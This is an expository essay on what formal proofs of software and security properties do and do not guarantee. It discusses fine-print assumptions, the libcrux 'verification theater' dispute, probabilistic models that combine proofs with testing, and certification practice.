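Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that people in computer security keep expecting too much of proofs because they confuse two kinds of claim. A deductive claim, such as Pythagoras's theorem, follows from axioms, and no observation can contradict it. An inductive claim generalises from observations, and the next observation may overturn it, as the first black swan overturned "all swans are white". The claim that a real system meets a theorem's assumptions is always inductive, so no proof can guarantee what the system will do, as Fetzer had argued in 1988.

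A simple inequality shows what the theorem does contribute. Let A be the statement that every assumption holds for the real system, and S the statement that the system has the proved property. Since A implies S,

P(S) ≥ P(A)

A proof that depends on twenty independent assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, has only about an 82% chance of guaranteeing the property, even if the theorem is certain. The system may be more likely than that to have the property, because it can have it even when an assumption is false. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, expect a large proof to keep some of its value when an assumption fails, but they know of no way to measure how much.

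They also point out that no attack can refute a valid proof. In a row-hammer attack, an attacker changes data in some memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones. A typical model of memory allows a cell to change only when the program writes to it, so a theorem about that model remains true after the attack. This makes the slogan hard to correct, because the developers of a system that has just failed can truthfully say that nobody has found a mistake in the proof.

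Like Koblitz and Menezes, Herley and van Oorschot dislike the phrase "provable security". If "security" means that nobody will come to harm, it is a claim about the world that nobody can prove. They quote the cryptographer Victor Shoup as saying that such proofs "essentially rule out all possible shortcuts", even ones nobody has imagined. That may be true of the mathematical scheme, but attackers target the program that implements it. One of their examples is a variant of SSH (a protocol for logging in to remote computers) that already had a security proof when it was attacked. The proof's model left out differences in how real programs report errors, and these differences revealed small pieces of the encrypted text.

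### What the word "verified" leaves out

The word "verified" leaves out the property, the exact system, the assumptions and the attacker, all of which a full claim would specify. Hülsing and Oliveira (2024), in *Formally-Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography*, warn that even among cryptographers the phrase "formally verified" has different meanings in different contexts.

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three meanings of "secure": a system may withstand the attacks people actually try in some period, all possible attacks, or every attack open to an attacker with specified powers. Researchers usually prove the third, but many other people take "secure" to mean the second. In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 along with a term such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The count is a rough measure because it would include pages explaining that seL4 is not unhackable.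 The seL4 project itself had such a page, which was Google's second result for "seL4 proofs".

Sometimes a proof is about something other than what its name suggests. In 2018, Dowling and Paterson published a proof about WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. To analyse its two phases separately, they added a message that the real protocol does not send. They were open about this, but someone who hears only that WireGuard has a proof will assume it covers the version they use. Murray and van Oorschot borrow the term "dangling proof" for a proof about a protocol that nobody has implemented.

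Vendors have commercial reasons to leave the conditions out. A verified product stands out from its competitors, and some government departments may buy only products that have passed an official evaluation, which at the highest level requires formal verification. Murray and van Oorschot add that nobody loses their job for buying a verified product. A buyer who mainly wants to avoid blame has little reason to ask what the theorem covers.

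### Assumptions far from the headline

Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which people tend to read after the disaster. Even experts find it hard to understand what a proof assumes and establishes. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told them that it took about a person-week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Another proof they discuss, about isolation between programs on Arm processors, depends on a processor model of about 7,000 lines. They found places where the model probably differs from every real Arm chip. They think the differences are harmless for that proof, but they had to study the model closely to conclude this.

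Publishing a proof's assumptions doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them. In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, the seL4 team finished a proof that the kernel prevents unwanted flows of information between separated programs. The team warned in its paper that programs might still communicate through some part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month of the team writing this, Anna Lyons found such a channel, which the team hadn't known about, on the type of processor the proof covered. The model had left out that part of the processor because the kernel never used it.

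They then set out to look for similar gaps with a more detailed model of the processor. The warning helped because it described what kind of gap to look for, but a customer who had read only the paper's title would not have seen the warning.

Some assumptions are requirements that the user has to meet. The same theorem holds only if the operator switches off interrupts, the signals that devices send to get the processor's attention. The software then has to check each device repeatedly. Many users would find this too restrictive, but the theorem does not cover a system with interrupts left on.

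### How well people read formal statements

Reading the specification helps only if the reader can tell what it allows. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether 62 adults could do this. The participants were recruited from the public through a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and from formal methods researchers by email. They saw a grid on which a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, along with a specification in signal temporal logic, which states what must happen and when. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win for blue.

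Suppose a specification requires blue to fetch the flag but does not forbid the squares next to a red player. It might allow both winning and losing plans, in which case the right answer would be "invalid". Participants could also answer "valid", or choose a separate "invalid" answer for specifications that no plan could meet. After some practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 specifications. They received $5, another 67 cents for each right answer, and a chance of a bonus for the best score.

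The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would average 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%.

Most of the mistakes involved specifications that allowed blue to lose, which people misjudged more than half the time. They judged valid specifications correctly more often than not. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. That habit is especially bad for security, where the reviewer has to find the one bad behaviour that a specification permits.

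Neither translating the symbols into English nor presenting the specification as a decision tree significantly improved the scores. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. The 13 people who knew the field well were also very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, though a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed in such a small group. The other 49 showed a detectable difference, but it was too small to be of practical use.

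The task was new to every participant, and it concerned games on a grid, not the security of software. Siu and colleagues decline to predict from the results how people would do with real robots. The study is stronger evidence against a common claim in their field, that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. They reviewed 25 papers that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

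They also describe earlier experiments, all with people who had some training in formal methods:

- Rick Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language, often fell back on the shortcuts of everyday reasoning, especially when a formula mentioned familiar things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.
- Andreas Bollin and a colleague tested students on Z. The students were right 89% of the time about the symbols, but only 63% of the time about operations that the specification left incomplete.
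- Ben Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers whether particular sequences of events satisfied formulas in another temporal logic. Their participants did better than those of Siu and colleagues, but they had only two possible answers and one sequence to consider at a time. They too had more difficulty when the right answer was no.

All four studies are about reading formal statements. None compared trust in a system between people told it had a proof and people told it had only passed tests. The claim that proofs make people overconfident about whole systems therefore rests on cases and arguments.

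### Whether proofs replace other precautions

A team that trusts its proof could plausibly test less or drop a second line of defence, but the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, and testing continued in some well-known projects. The seL4 developers still test every change. HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, went into Firefox and Linux, where other developers reviewed and tested it on many kinds of machine.

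Teams often change their software, or limit how people may use it, to make a proof possible. Murray and van Oorschot worry that these changes may differ from the ones that would stop real attacks, though researchers probably assume the two sets are nearly the same. A change made for a proof may only slow the system down, and it may even create a weakness that the proof cannot detect. For example, the seL4 team noted that the scheduler they introduced for their information-flow proof might itself leak information through timing. Murray and van Oorschot present their argument as a thought experiment, and they found almost no discussion of how the two sets of changes compare in real projects.

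They also see a moral hazard, because the easiest way to fix a failed proof may be to assume a weaker attacker. The theorem is then true and the announcement looks the same, but users have less protection.

### The libcrux dispute

In early 2025, Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography, said on its website that formal verification gave users of its library libcrux "the highest level of assurance" that it was "free of bugs". That November, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that the library's signature code produced different keys from the same starting data on different computers. The cause was a mistake in unverified code that replaced a processor instruction on machines that lacked it. Cryspen fixed the mistake, but an outside developer filed the public security advisory.

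On 5 February 2026 Symbolic Software, a rival of Cryspen, published *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*, which eventually listed five more faults in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a program omitted a check that the relevant standard requires. In another, a message counter was so small that it could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which would undermine the encryption. Symbolic Software called the general pattern "verification theater", meaning formal methods that appear rigorous but are not.

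Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), agreeing that verified libraries have bugs and need testing as much as any others. In nine years, the specifications of HACL*, which Bhargavan had also worked on, had needed correcting twice. More often, the faults were in its small unverified parts. Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux so far.

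Symbolic Software answered the same day with three examples. Its post now bears the title Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), after a company that Cryspen spun off in June, as Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains. Two of the examples were errors in the specification of ML-KEM, the post-quantum encryption standard. One concerned a step that turns a compressed number x of d bits back into a larger one, which the standard defines as

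⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, so adding half the divisor first rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, the right number for the opposite step, compression. For d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gave 832. The program used the correct formula, so a completed proof attempt should have failed and exposed the discrepancy. But the build settings made the verifier accept that part of the proof without checking it.

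The third example was a false lemma (a minor theorem used in a larger proof), which stated in effect that every number between 0 and 4,095 is 0 or 1. It had also gone unchecked because the default settings skipped slow proofs, yet the project's status page listed the file as verified for correctness. Bhargavan wrote in the post that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automatic run that switched the slow proofs on.

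Which side is right depends on what "verified code" means. Bhargavan's statement is true if it means only that nobody had found wrong behaviour in a program whose proof had been through the verifier, because the running code was correct in both places where the specification was wrong. But users would reasonably take "verified" to mean that somebody had checked a proof connecting the program to the standard, and nobody had done that for these parts. On that reading, Symbolic Software's criticism is sound and serious.

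"Verification theater" still seems too harsh for the library as a whole. Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software later collected the findings in *Verification Theatre* (2026), which counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. None involved running code that violated a properly checked theorem. But one of the bugs outside the proofs caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. Kobeissi found the same types of failure around Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and reports that the two projects differ greatly in how they document their proofs, run them and explain what they cover.

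Both firms had a commercial interest in the dispute. Cryspen sells support for libcrux. Symbolic Software sells security audits. It later released a competing library for one of the standards involved and advertised it with speed comparisons against Cryspen's. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes before adopting them, while Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and be patient. Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports*, a summary of a news report, quotes a critic who thought Kobeissi's handling of the affair was neither in good faith nor proportional. Bhargavan conceded to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a commentary that sides with Kobeissi.

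Cryspen did change its documentation. By April 2026 its product page, *libcrux*, claimed only that verification removes certain kinds of bugs "from large sections of its codebase", and described the library as a pre-release. In its *Security Policy*, Cryspen now promises advisories for releases that fix bugs. But the package's documentation still opens with "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library", just above a more careful description.

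### Proofs that nobody reads

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem as their colleagues examine it, and that a written proof is not enough by itself. They thought proofs about programs would never get this attention, because people who verify programs have no such community of readers. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, quotes their conclusion that the whole effort is therefore "bound to fail".

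They were right that people wouldn't read such long proofs. Nobody will read the 180 million lines that Claude wrote about the fuzz harnesses. But a proof checker now does much of the checking they thought only readers could do, and does it better. Readers took 14 years to find the mistake in the published proof about OCB2. A proof's length is no reason to doubt it as long as the checker actually runs, which it did not for parts of libcrux.

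A mathematician who works through a proof will also often notice problems that a checker cannot, such as an odd definition or a theorem too weak to be worth proving. Keles argues that this is why it was once acceptable to call seL4 or CompCert simply "verified". Each proof had taken experts years and put their reputations at stake, and other researchers had reviewed the work and built on it, so it was reasonable to assume that the theorems meant something. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, but the number of experts who can spend a week on a theorem, as Pierce did, has not grown that fast.

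Some proofs leave people more to read than others. Experts can study the common form and machine model of the 239 fuzz-harness theorems once, but someone has to read each harness separately. The Signal theorems depend on 18,000 lines of definitions, which is a lot to read, and most of those definitions will be of little use for the next protocol.

Böhme thinks a systematic search for counterexamples can replace the social process. Someone looks for a real attack on a system with a proof, then repairs both the system and the method that missed the attack, and starts again. The seL4 team did something like this after Lyons's discovery. The idea comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that mathematical theorems develop in much the same way. The search works even if nobody reads the proofs, but somebody has to do it. The wrong formula in libcrux had been in the specification since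 August 2024, and Symbolic Software reported it about 18 months later, when it was already in a dispute with the company that develops libcrux.

### Tests have fine print too

People read too much into tests in a similar way. A test does run the real program, but people wrongly extend its result from the cases somebody tried to all the others. Murray and van Oorschot point out that fuzzing also gives only a qualified guarantee. It rules out memory errors only if the program never reaches a state that the fuzzer didn't put it in. That assumption is almost certainly false for any substantial program, yet fuzzing reports seldom include it.

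The libcrux bug that produced different keys on different machines is a good example. Bhargavan, who had written the faulty code, tested it on modern Arm computers, which have the special instruction and so never ran the replacement. The tests passed, and nobody had written down that the results applied only to machines with that instruction.

A proof gives critics more to work with. Because Cryspen had written a specification and made it public, Symbolic Software could compare it line by line with the published standard and find the wrong formula. Herley and van Oorschot write that a formal guarantee is valuable because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". Their example is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key. Its security depends on a small number of well-understood assumptions. When reports appeared that the US National Security Agency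 could read some traffic protected by it, researchers used those assumptions to work out where the weakness probably was.

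## How to combine evidence from proofs and tests

Someone who has both a proof and a long record of passed tests still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. Engineers who license aircraft and nuclear reactors have worked on this problem for decades, and they usually want to estimate how often the system will fail. They can do this directly from passed tests, but to do it from a proof they must first estimate how likely the proof's model and assumptions are to fit the real system.

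### What a record of passed tests supports

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in real use. If testers draw n inputs independently from real use, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Nobody knows p, but a large p would make a clean record unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

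(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If a program passes 1,000 tests, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails at most about three times in 1,000.

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) accept such a figure only if each input is exactly as likely in the tests as in real operation and the testers can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. They think this kind of testing can support claims down to about one failure in 10,000 uses, which takes 30,000 tests by the 3/n rule.

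### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable than that. Aviation rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected during the life of an aircraft type. Littlewood and Rushby derive a maximum failure rate from this requirement. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, each with ten ways to fail catastrophically, then each of those 100 kinds of failure may occur no more than about once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

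By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one computer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. Software that exactly met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

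Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again, so an observer must see a billion hours without failure before concluding that the system has an even chance of lasting another billion.

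Fixing bugs during testing does not close the gap, because the faults that cause frequent failures are removed first, leaving the rarer ones. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini describe, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only if the repaired program runs for a long time.

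Testing works better for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough even for their target. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second. Looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that judges the results is right. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion emergencies, compared with once in ten million for an earlier plant.

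### When an attacker picks the inputs

The failure rate p depends on who uses the program. If F is the set of inputs on which it fails, and w(x) is the fraction of uses in which input x occurs, then p is the sum of w(x) over all x in F. An attacker who knows one member of F can submit it every time, making p equal to 1. Java's absolute-value function would fail every time for such an attacker, though it almost never fails on random inputs. The 20 MB input that exposed a bug in one of the fuzzed libraries would also have added almost nothing to p in ordinary use.

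A limit on the error rate calculated from fuzzing applies only to the mixture of inputs the fuzzers generated, which differs from what users or attackers send. For example, applied to the 105.8 million fuzzing runs of lean-zip, the 3/n rule would put the rate of memory errors in its Lean code below about one in 35 million, but only for that mixture. The rule also requires independent tests, and many fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones, so their tests are not independent.

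### Adding a proof as a probability

Let θ be the probability that the real system has no relevant fault, which differs from the probability that the proof is valid. If the proved property rules out every relevant fault, then θ equals P(S) in the earlier inequality and is at least the probability that all the proof's assumptions hold.

A system without faults never fails, so if the probability that a system has no faults is θ, the probability that it will get through any period of use without failing is at least θ. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of a system that will face 10,000 emergencies in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will handle them all, testers would have to show that it fails in at most one in 100,000 emergencies. Someone who is 90% sure that the system has no faults can be just as confident without that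 evidence.

The same lower limit applies when an attacker chooses the inputs, provided that "relevant faults" includes everything the attacker could exploit, because no input can trigger a fault that does not exist. The limit from testing does not hold in that case, which seems to me the best reason to want a proof for security.

But θ = 0.9 leaves a 10% chance of faults, and it doesn't measure how bad they would be. Strigini and Povyakalo think few people would accept an aircraft with a 10% chance of containing faults that cause a disaster on one flight in 100. Tests can reduce this worry, because software that bad would soon fail them.

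To combine the two kinds of evidence, suppose the system either has no faults, with probability θ, or fails with probability p on each use. After n passed tests, Bayes' rule gives the expected chance of failure on the next use:

(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Nobody knows p, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that makes the result worst. They prove that this also covers people who spread their belief over many values of p. The table shows the results for θ = 0.9 and n = 1,000.

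| Failure rate p if there are faults | Chance of faults after 1,000 passed tests | Expected chance of failure on the next use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0005% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.9% | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

A high failure rate is almost impossible after so many passes, and a very low one does little harm, so the worst case is in between, close to one failure in 1,000. A test run of 1,000 has a fair chance of missing a failure rate that low. The bound is therefore about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ for θ = 0.9 and 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ for θ = 0.99.

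When θ is close to 1, the bound is roughly 0.37 × (1 − θ)/n. Reducing the doubt about the proof, 1 − θ, by a factor of ten therefore lowers the bound about as much as running ten times as many tests. To get an expected failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per use, someone with θ = 0.99 needs about 3.7 million tests, compared with three billion under the 3/n rule. The comparison is rough because the rule gives a 95% limit, while the new bound is on an average.

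Assuming the worst case gives a much higher expected failure rate than treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely if there are faults. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that the second assumption's apparent caution is deceptive. It implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average, but a system that fails that often would almost never pass 1,000 tests, so passing them removes nearly all the doubt. With θ = 0.9, the expected failure rate under this assumption is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, some 350 times lower than the worst case.

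The result is less useful for long periods. If θ is 0.5 and a fleet of cars has used a system for a year without a failure, the chance of another year without one is above 80% even in the worst case. Over a much longer period, the worst-case chance falls towards 50%. A single relevant failure also reduces θ to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this sensitivity, which some people may find too fragile. They argue that when a supposedly fault-free product fails, engineers should take it out of service, find the cause, and start again with what is in effect a new product.

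### Two channels, one possibly perfect

Littlewood and Rushby consider systems that have a simple backup. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems for shutting down its reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. Its designers had to show only that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, and the reactor would fail to shut down only if both systems failed.

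If two ordinary programs each fail once in 1,000 demands, it is wrong to multiply and conclude that both fail together once in a million. Experiments have shown that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the backup, B, by a different number, the probability p_B that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Let p_A be the chance that the main system, A, fails on a given demand. Even if an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does,

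P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

Multiplication is correct here because whether the backup is perfect is a property of the whole backup and does not change from one demand to the next. If the main system fails on a difficult demand, that is no evidence about whether the backup is perfect.

Similar reasoning applies to the safety program around the refrigerator's neural network. If the network proposes an unsafe correction in one hour out of 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the override is faulty, an unsafe correction gets through at most about once in 100,000 hours. But a backup can also act when it should not. At Sizewell B, for example, either system could shut down a healthy reactor.

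### How shared mistakes break independence

The simple product assumes that p_A and p_B are known. In practice people estimate them, and one discovery can undermine both estimates. If the main system fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the backup's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared causes into one probability, C, and assume that the system always fails if a shared cause is present. The bound becomes

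C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻² as plausible, cautious values, which give a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Beyond this point, a better proof of the backup would barely lower the total unless C, the chance of a shared mistake, also fell.

One of Littlewood and Rushby's examples is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines in 2005 on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands, yet the system rated it the healthier of the two fuel computers. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both failures to the same wrong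 idea about how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy, so a proof that each component met its own requirements would not have helped.

Proofs and tests of a single program can also share a mistake. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone misread a requirement and put the same misreading into both the specification and the expected test results. The program will then pass every test, so passing more tests does not reduce the 1%. If such a misreading would cause a failure once in 1,000 uses, it adds 10⁻⁵ to the expected failure rate. The formula with θ and n leaves this out because it assumes that the tests detect any failure that occurs.

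### Where θ could come from

θ is the hardest number to obtain. One possible source is the record of earlier products from the same team and method. For an observer who starts with no opinion and has seen n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten fault-free products would therefore justify θ = 11/12, or about 0.92, and it would take 98 to justify 0.99. The new product also has to be similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

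Another way to estimate the chance that a program has no faults left is to use the rate at which the verification method catches them. If programs of a certain kind contain two faults on average before verification, and verification removes 95% of them, then 0.1 faults remain on average. If faults occur independently, the chance that none remain is about 90%.

Both calculations depend on knowing which earlier products had no faults, and nobody can be certain of that. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest assuming only that a product with a long clean record has a very low failure rate. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the two-channel result to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

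Experts could also estimate θ directly, but people judge probabilities well mainly when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in critical software see few products and seldom learn how reliable each one was. Littlewood and Rushby thought values of p_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 were credible, but admitted that nobody had experience of assessing it. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed an experiment to test the theory. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini was still asking what regulators should do about expensive safety analyses that "are so often wrong".

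The earlier count of bugs in proved software gives a rough idea of such a record. All of those bugs lay outside the proved code, so θ could be high for the claim that the proved code has no fault of the kind the theorem excludes, but should be low for the claim that the whole program has no faults. Anyone who quotes a value of θ needs to state which faults it covers.

### When a proof may replace a test

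Certification rules mostly don't assign a value to θ. In aviation, they set conditions under which a developer may use a proof in place of a required test. The main guidance for aircraft software is DO-178C, and a 2011 supplement, DO-333, covers formal methods.

DO-333 requires a notation with a precise mathematical meaning. The developer must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and must state and justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the property still holds for the compiled code.

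Testers normally show how thorough their tests are by measuring how much of the code the tests run. A proof runs no code, so DO-333 requires other evidence of completeness. The developer must show that the proofs cover every requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no code or data flow that the requirements do not call for. The sorting program that returned an empty list would fail the second check, because its requirements omitted something essential. Some testing on the real computer is still compulsory, because a proof about a model of the hardware cannot show that the hardware matches the model.

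### What proofs and tests found in SHOLIS

SHOLIS, a system that warns naval crews when conditions are unsafe for helicopters, is one of the few projects whose developers recorded the results of both proof and testing. According to *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000), the developers did about 150 proofs of the specification by hand, having written it in the formal language Z. A tool broke the proofs of the code down into about 9,000 small claims and proved most of them automatically.

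The table gives the shares of faults and effort from a seminar slide, *Fault Breakdown*. The last column is the share of faults divided by the share of effort. Most of the remaining faults turned up during ordinary design and coding.

| Phase | Faults found | Effort | Faults relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
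| Integration tests | 1.25% | 1% | 1.3 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Acceptance tests | 1.25% | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| Unit tests | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |

The most efficient phase was therefore careful reasoning about the specification on paper, without machine checking. People found some of the faults only because writing a proof required them to work out exactly what the specification meant. The proofs also exposed 11 operations with contradictory requirements and seven with missing cases.

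The ranking is less reliable than it looks. King and colleagues stress that SHOLIS was a commercial project, not an experiment, and that they had not analysed how serious the faults were. The proofs about the specification also came early, when there were still plenty of faults to find. For the code, the proofs found more faults for the effort than unit testing did, even though much of the unit testing came before most of the proofs and so had more faults left to find.

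The kinds of fault each method found are more informative than the number. The code proofs mostly revealed rare conditions that could have caused an overflow or a similar error. They also showed how the system could reach a clearly invalid state, which a developer then reproduced by pressing a few buttons. Unit and integration tests found faults in two small but critical calculations with fractions, where the proof tool could not reason precisely about rounding. The system tests often found mistakes in the requirements or in their translation into Z, which no proof that the code matched the Z specification could have found.

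The team also relied on the proofs to remove a safeguard. The compiler could insert checks that stop the program on an overflow or an out-of-range array index, but these made SHOLIS too slow. Since the proofs had ruled out such errors, the developers switched the checks off. That was reasonable, but the checks might have caught errors introduced by the compiler or the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. The developers found one compiler bug, in the optimiser, and switched the optimiser off too.

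### Running the model and the program on the same inputs

Tests can also check the link between a proof and the real program. If the model can run, testers can give the model and the program the same inputs and compare the results. Suppose the model provably meets the specification on every input. Wherever the program gives the same result as the model, it meets the specification too, so

failure rate of the program ≤ rate of disagreement with the model

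If a verified system and the real one agree on n inputs drawn from real use, the 3/n rule limits how often they disagree, and therefore how often the real system violates the proved property. In Anthropic's comparison of a verified Python interpreter with CPython, about one random program in 2,000 gave different results, so anything proved about the results of such programs also holds for CPython in all but about one case in 2,000.

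Comparing the program with a proven model adds nothing if testers can check each output directly against the specification. For a sorting program, they could get the same 3/n bound by checking its outputs, without any model or proof. The comparison is more useful for properties that can't be checked from a single output, such as whether a protocol keeps a key secret whatever an attacker sends.

Combining proofs and tests is also useful when the model consists of small parts. Testers can compare each instruction in a processor model with a real chip many times, while a proof covers the ways a program combines those instructions. The Signal proof covered about 140,000 instructions, and nobody could test every order in which such a program might run them.

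Agreement between the model and the program covers only what the testers compare, so comparing outputs would miss a timing leak. Comparing handshake messages would also have missed KRACK, an attack on Wi-Fi, unless the testers had recorded when each device installed its key and reset its counter. An attacker will look for the rare input on which the model and program differ, so it makes sense to add extreme values and unusual sequences to the random inputs. These extra tests do not count towards n.

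### Revising the model after each counterexample

When a comparison or an attack exposes a gap, the developers could simply fix the program. In the search for counterexamples that Böhme proposes, they correct the proof's model as well. The procedure, which Böhme calls meta-verification, keeps track of the system, the assumptions, the properties and the formal framework used for the proof:

1. Prove that the system has the properties under the assumptions.
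2. Attack the real system.
3. If an attack works, change the assumptions, properties or framework until the formal analysis recognises it as a violation in the unchanged system.
4. Fix the system, prove it again, and return to the second step.

The third step distinguishes this from ordinary bug fixing. If the old proof still holds for the system that somebody has just broken, the model still has the gap, and a similar attack may also work.

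In the vaccine refrigerator example, the proof assumes that the weather and the door shift the temperature by at most 0.5 °C in an hour, and the override allows corrections that aim for temperatures up to 2.5 °C from the ideal 5 °C. Suppose the hospital records a shift of 0.8 °C. A refrigerator aiming for 7.4 °C could then reach 8.2 °C, which is too warm. The engineers first change the assumption to 0.8 °C, and the old proof fails. They then lower the override's limit to 2.2 °C, and the proof succeeds because the temperature now stays within 2.2 + 0.8 = 3 °C of the ideal. They still have to ask whether a door left open all afternoon could shift the temperature by more than 0.8 °C in an hour.

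A proof's written assumptions are a good place to start an attack. Böhme cites researchers who studied two security designs for small devices, both with published proofs. They identified nine assumptions and showed how an attacker could exploit each one.

Each fix produces a new program, so strictly speaking the count of passed tests starts again from zero. A proof is easier to renew. The developers may have to repair it after the fix, but if the proof checker accepts it for the changed program, they know that the proved property still holds. They do not need another thousand or million clean test runs to recover that part of the evidence.

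The procedure stops when nobody can find another attack. That result is hard to interpret because attackers do not try inputs at random. Böhme suggests that a company offer a reward for a working attack. If nobody claims it, that is some evidence that finding an attack costs more than the reward. But someone who finds an attack may be able to sell it elsewhere for more. According to figures Böhme quotes, brokers were paying $2.5 to $3 million for a complete attack on a phone, so an unclaimed reward of $10,000 would be very weak evidence that a phone was secure.
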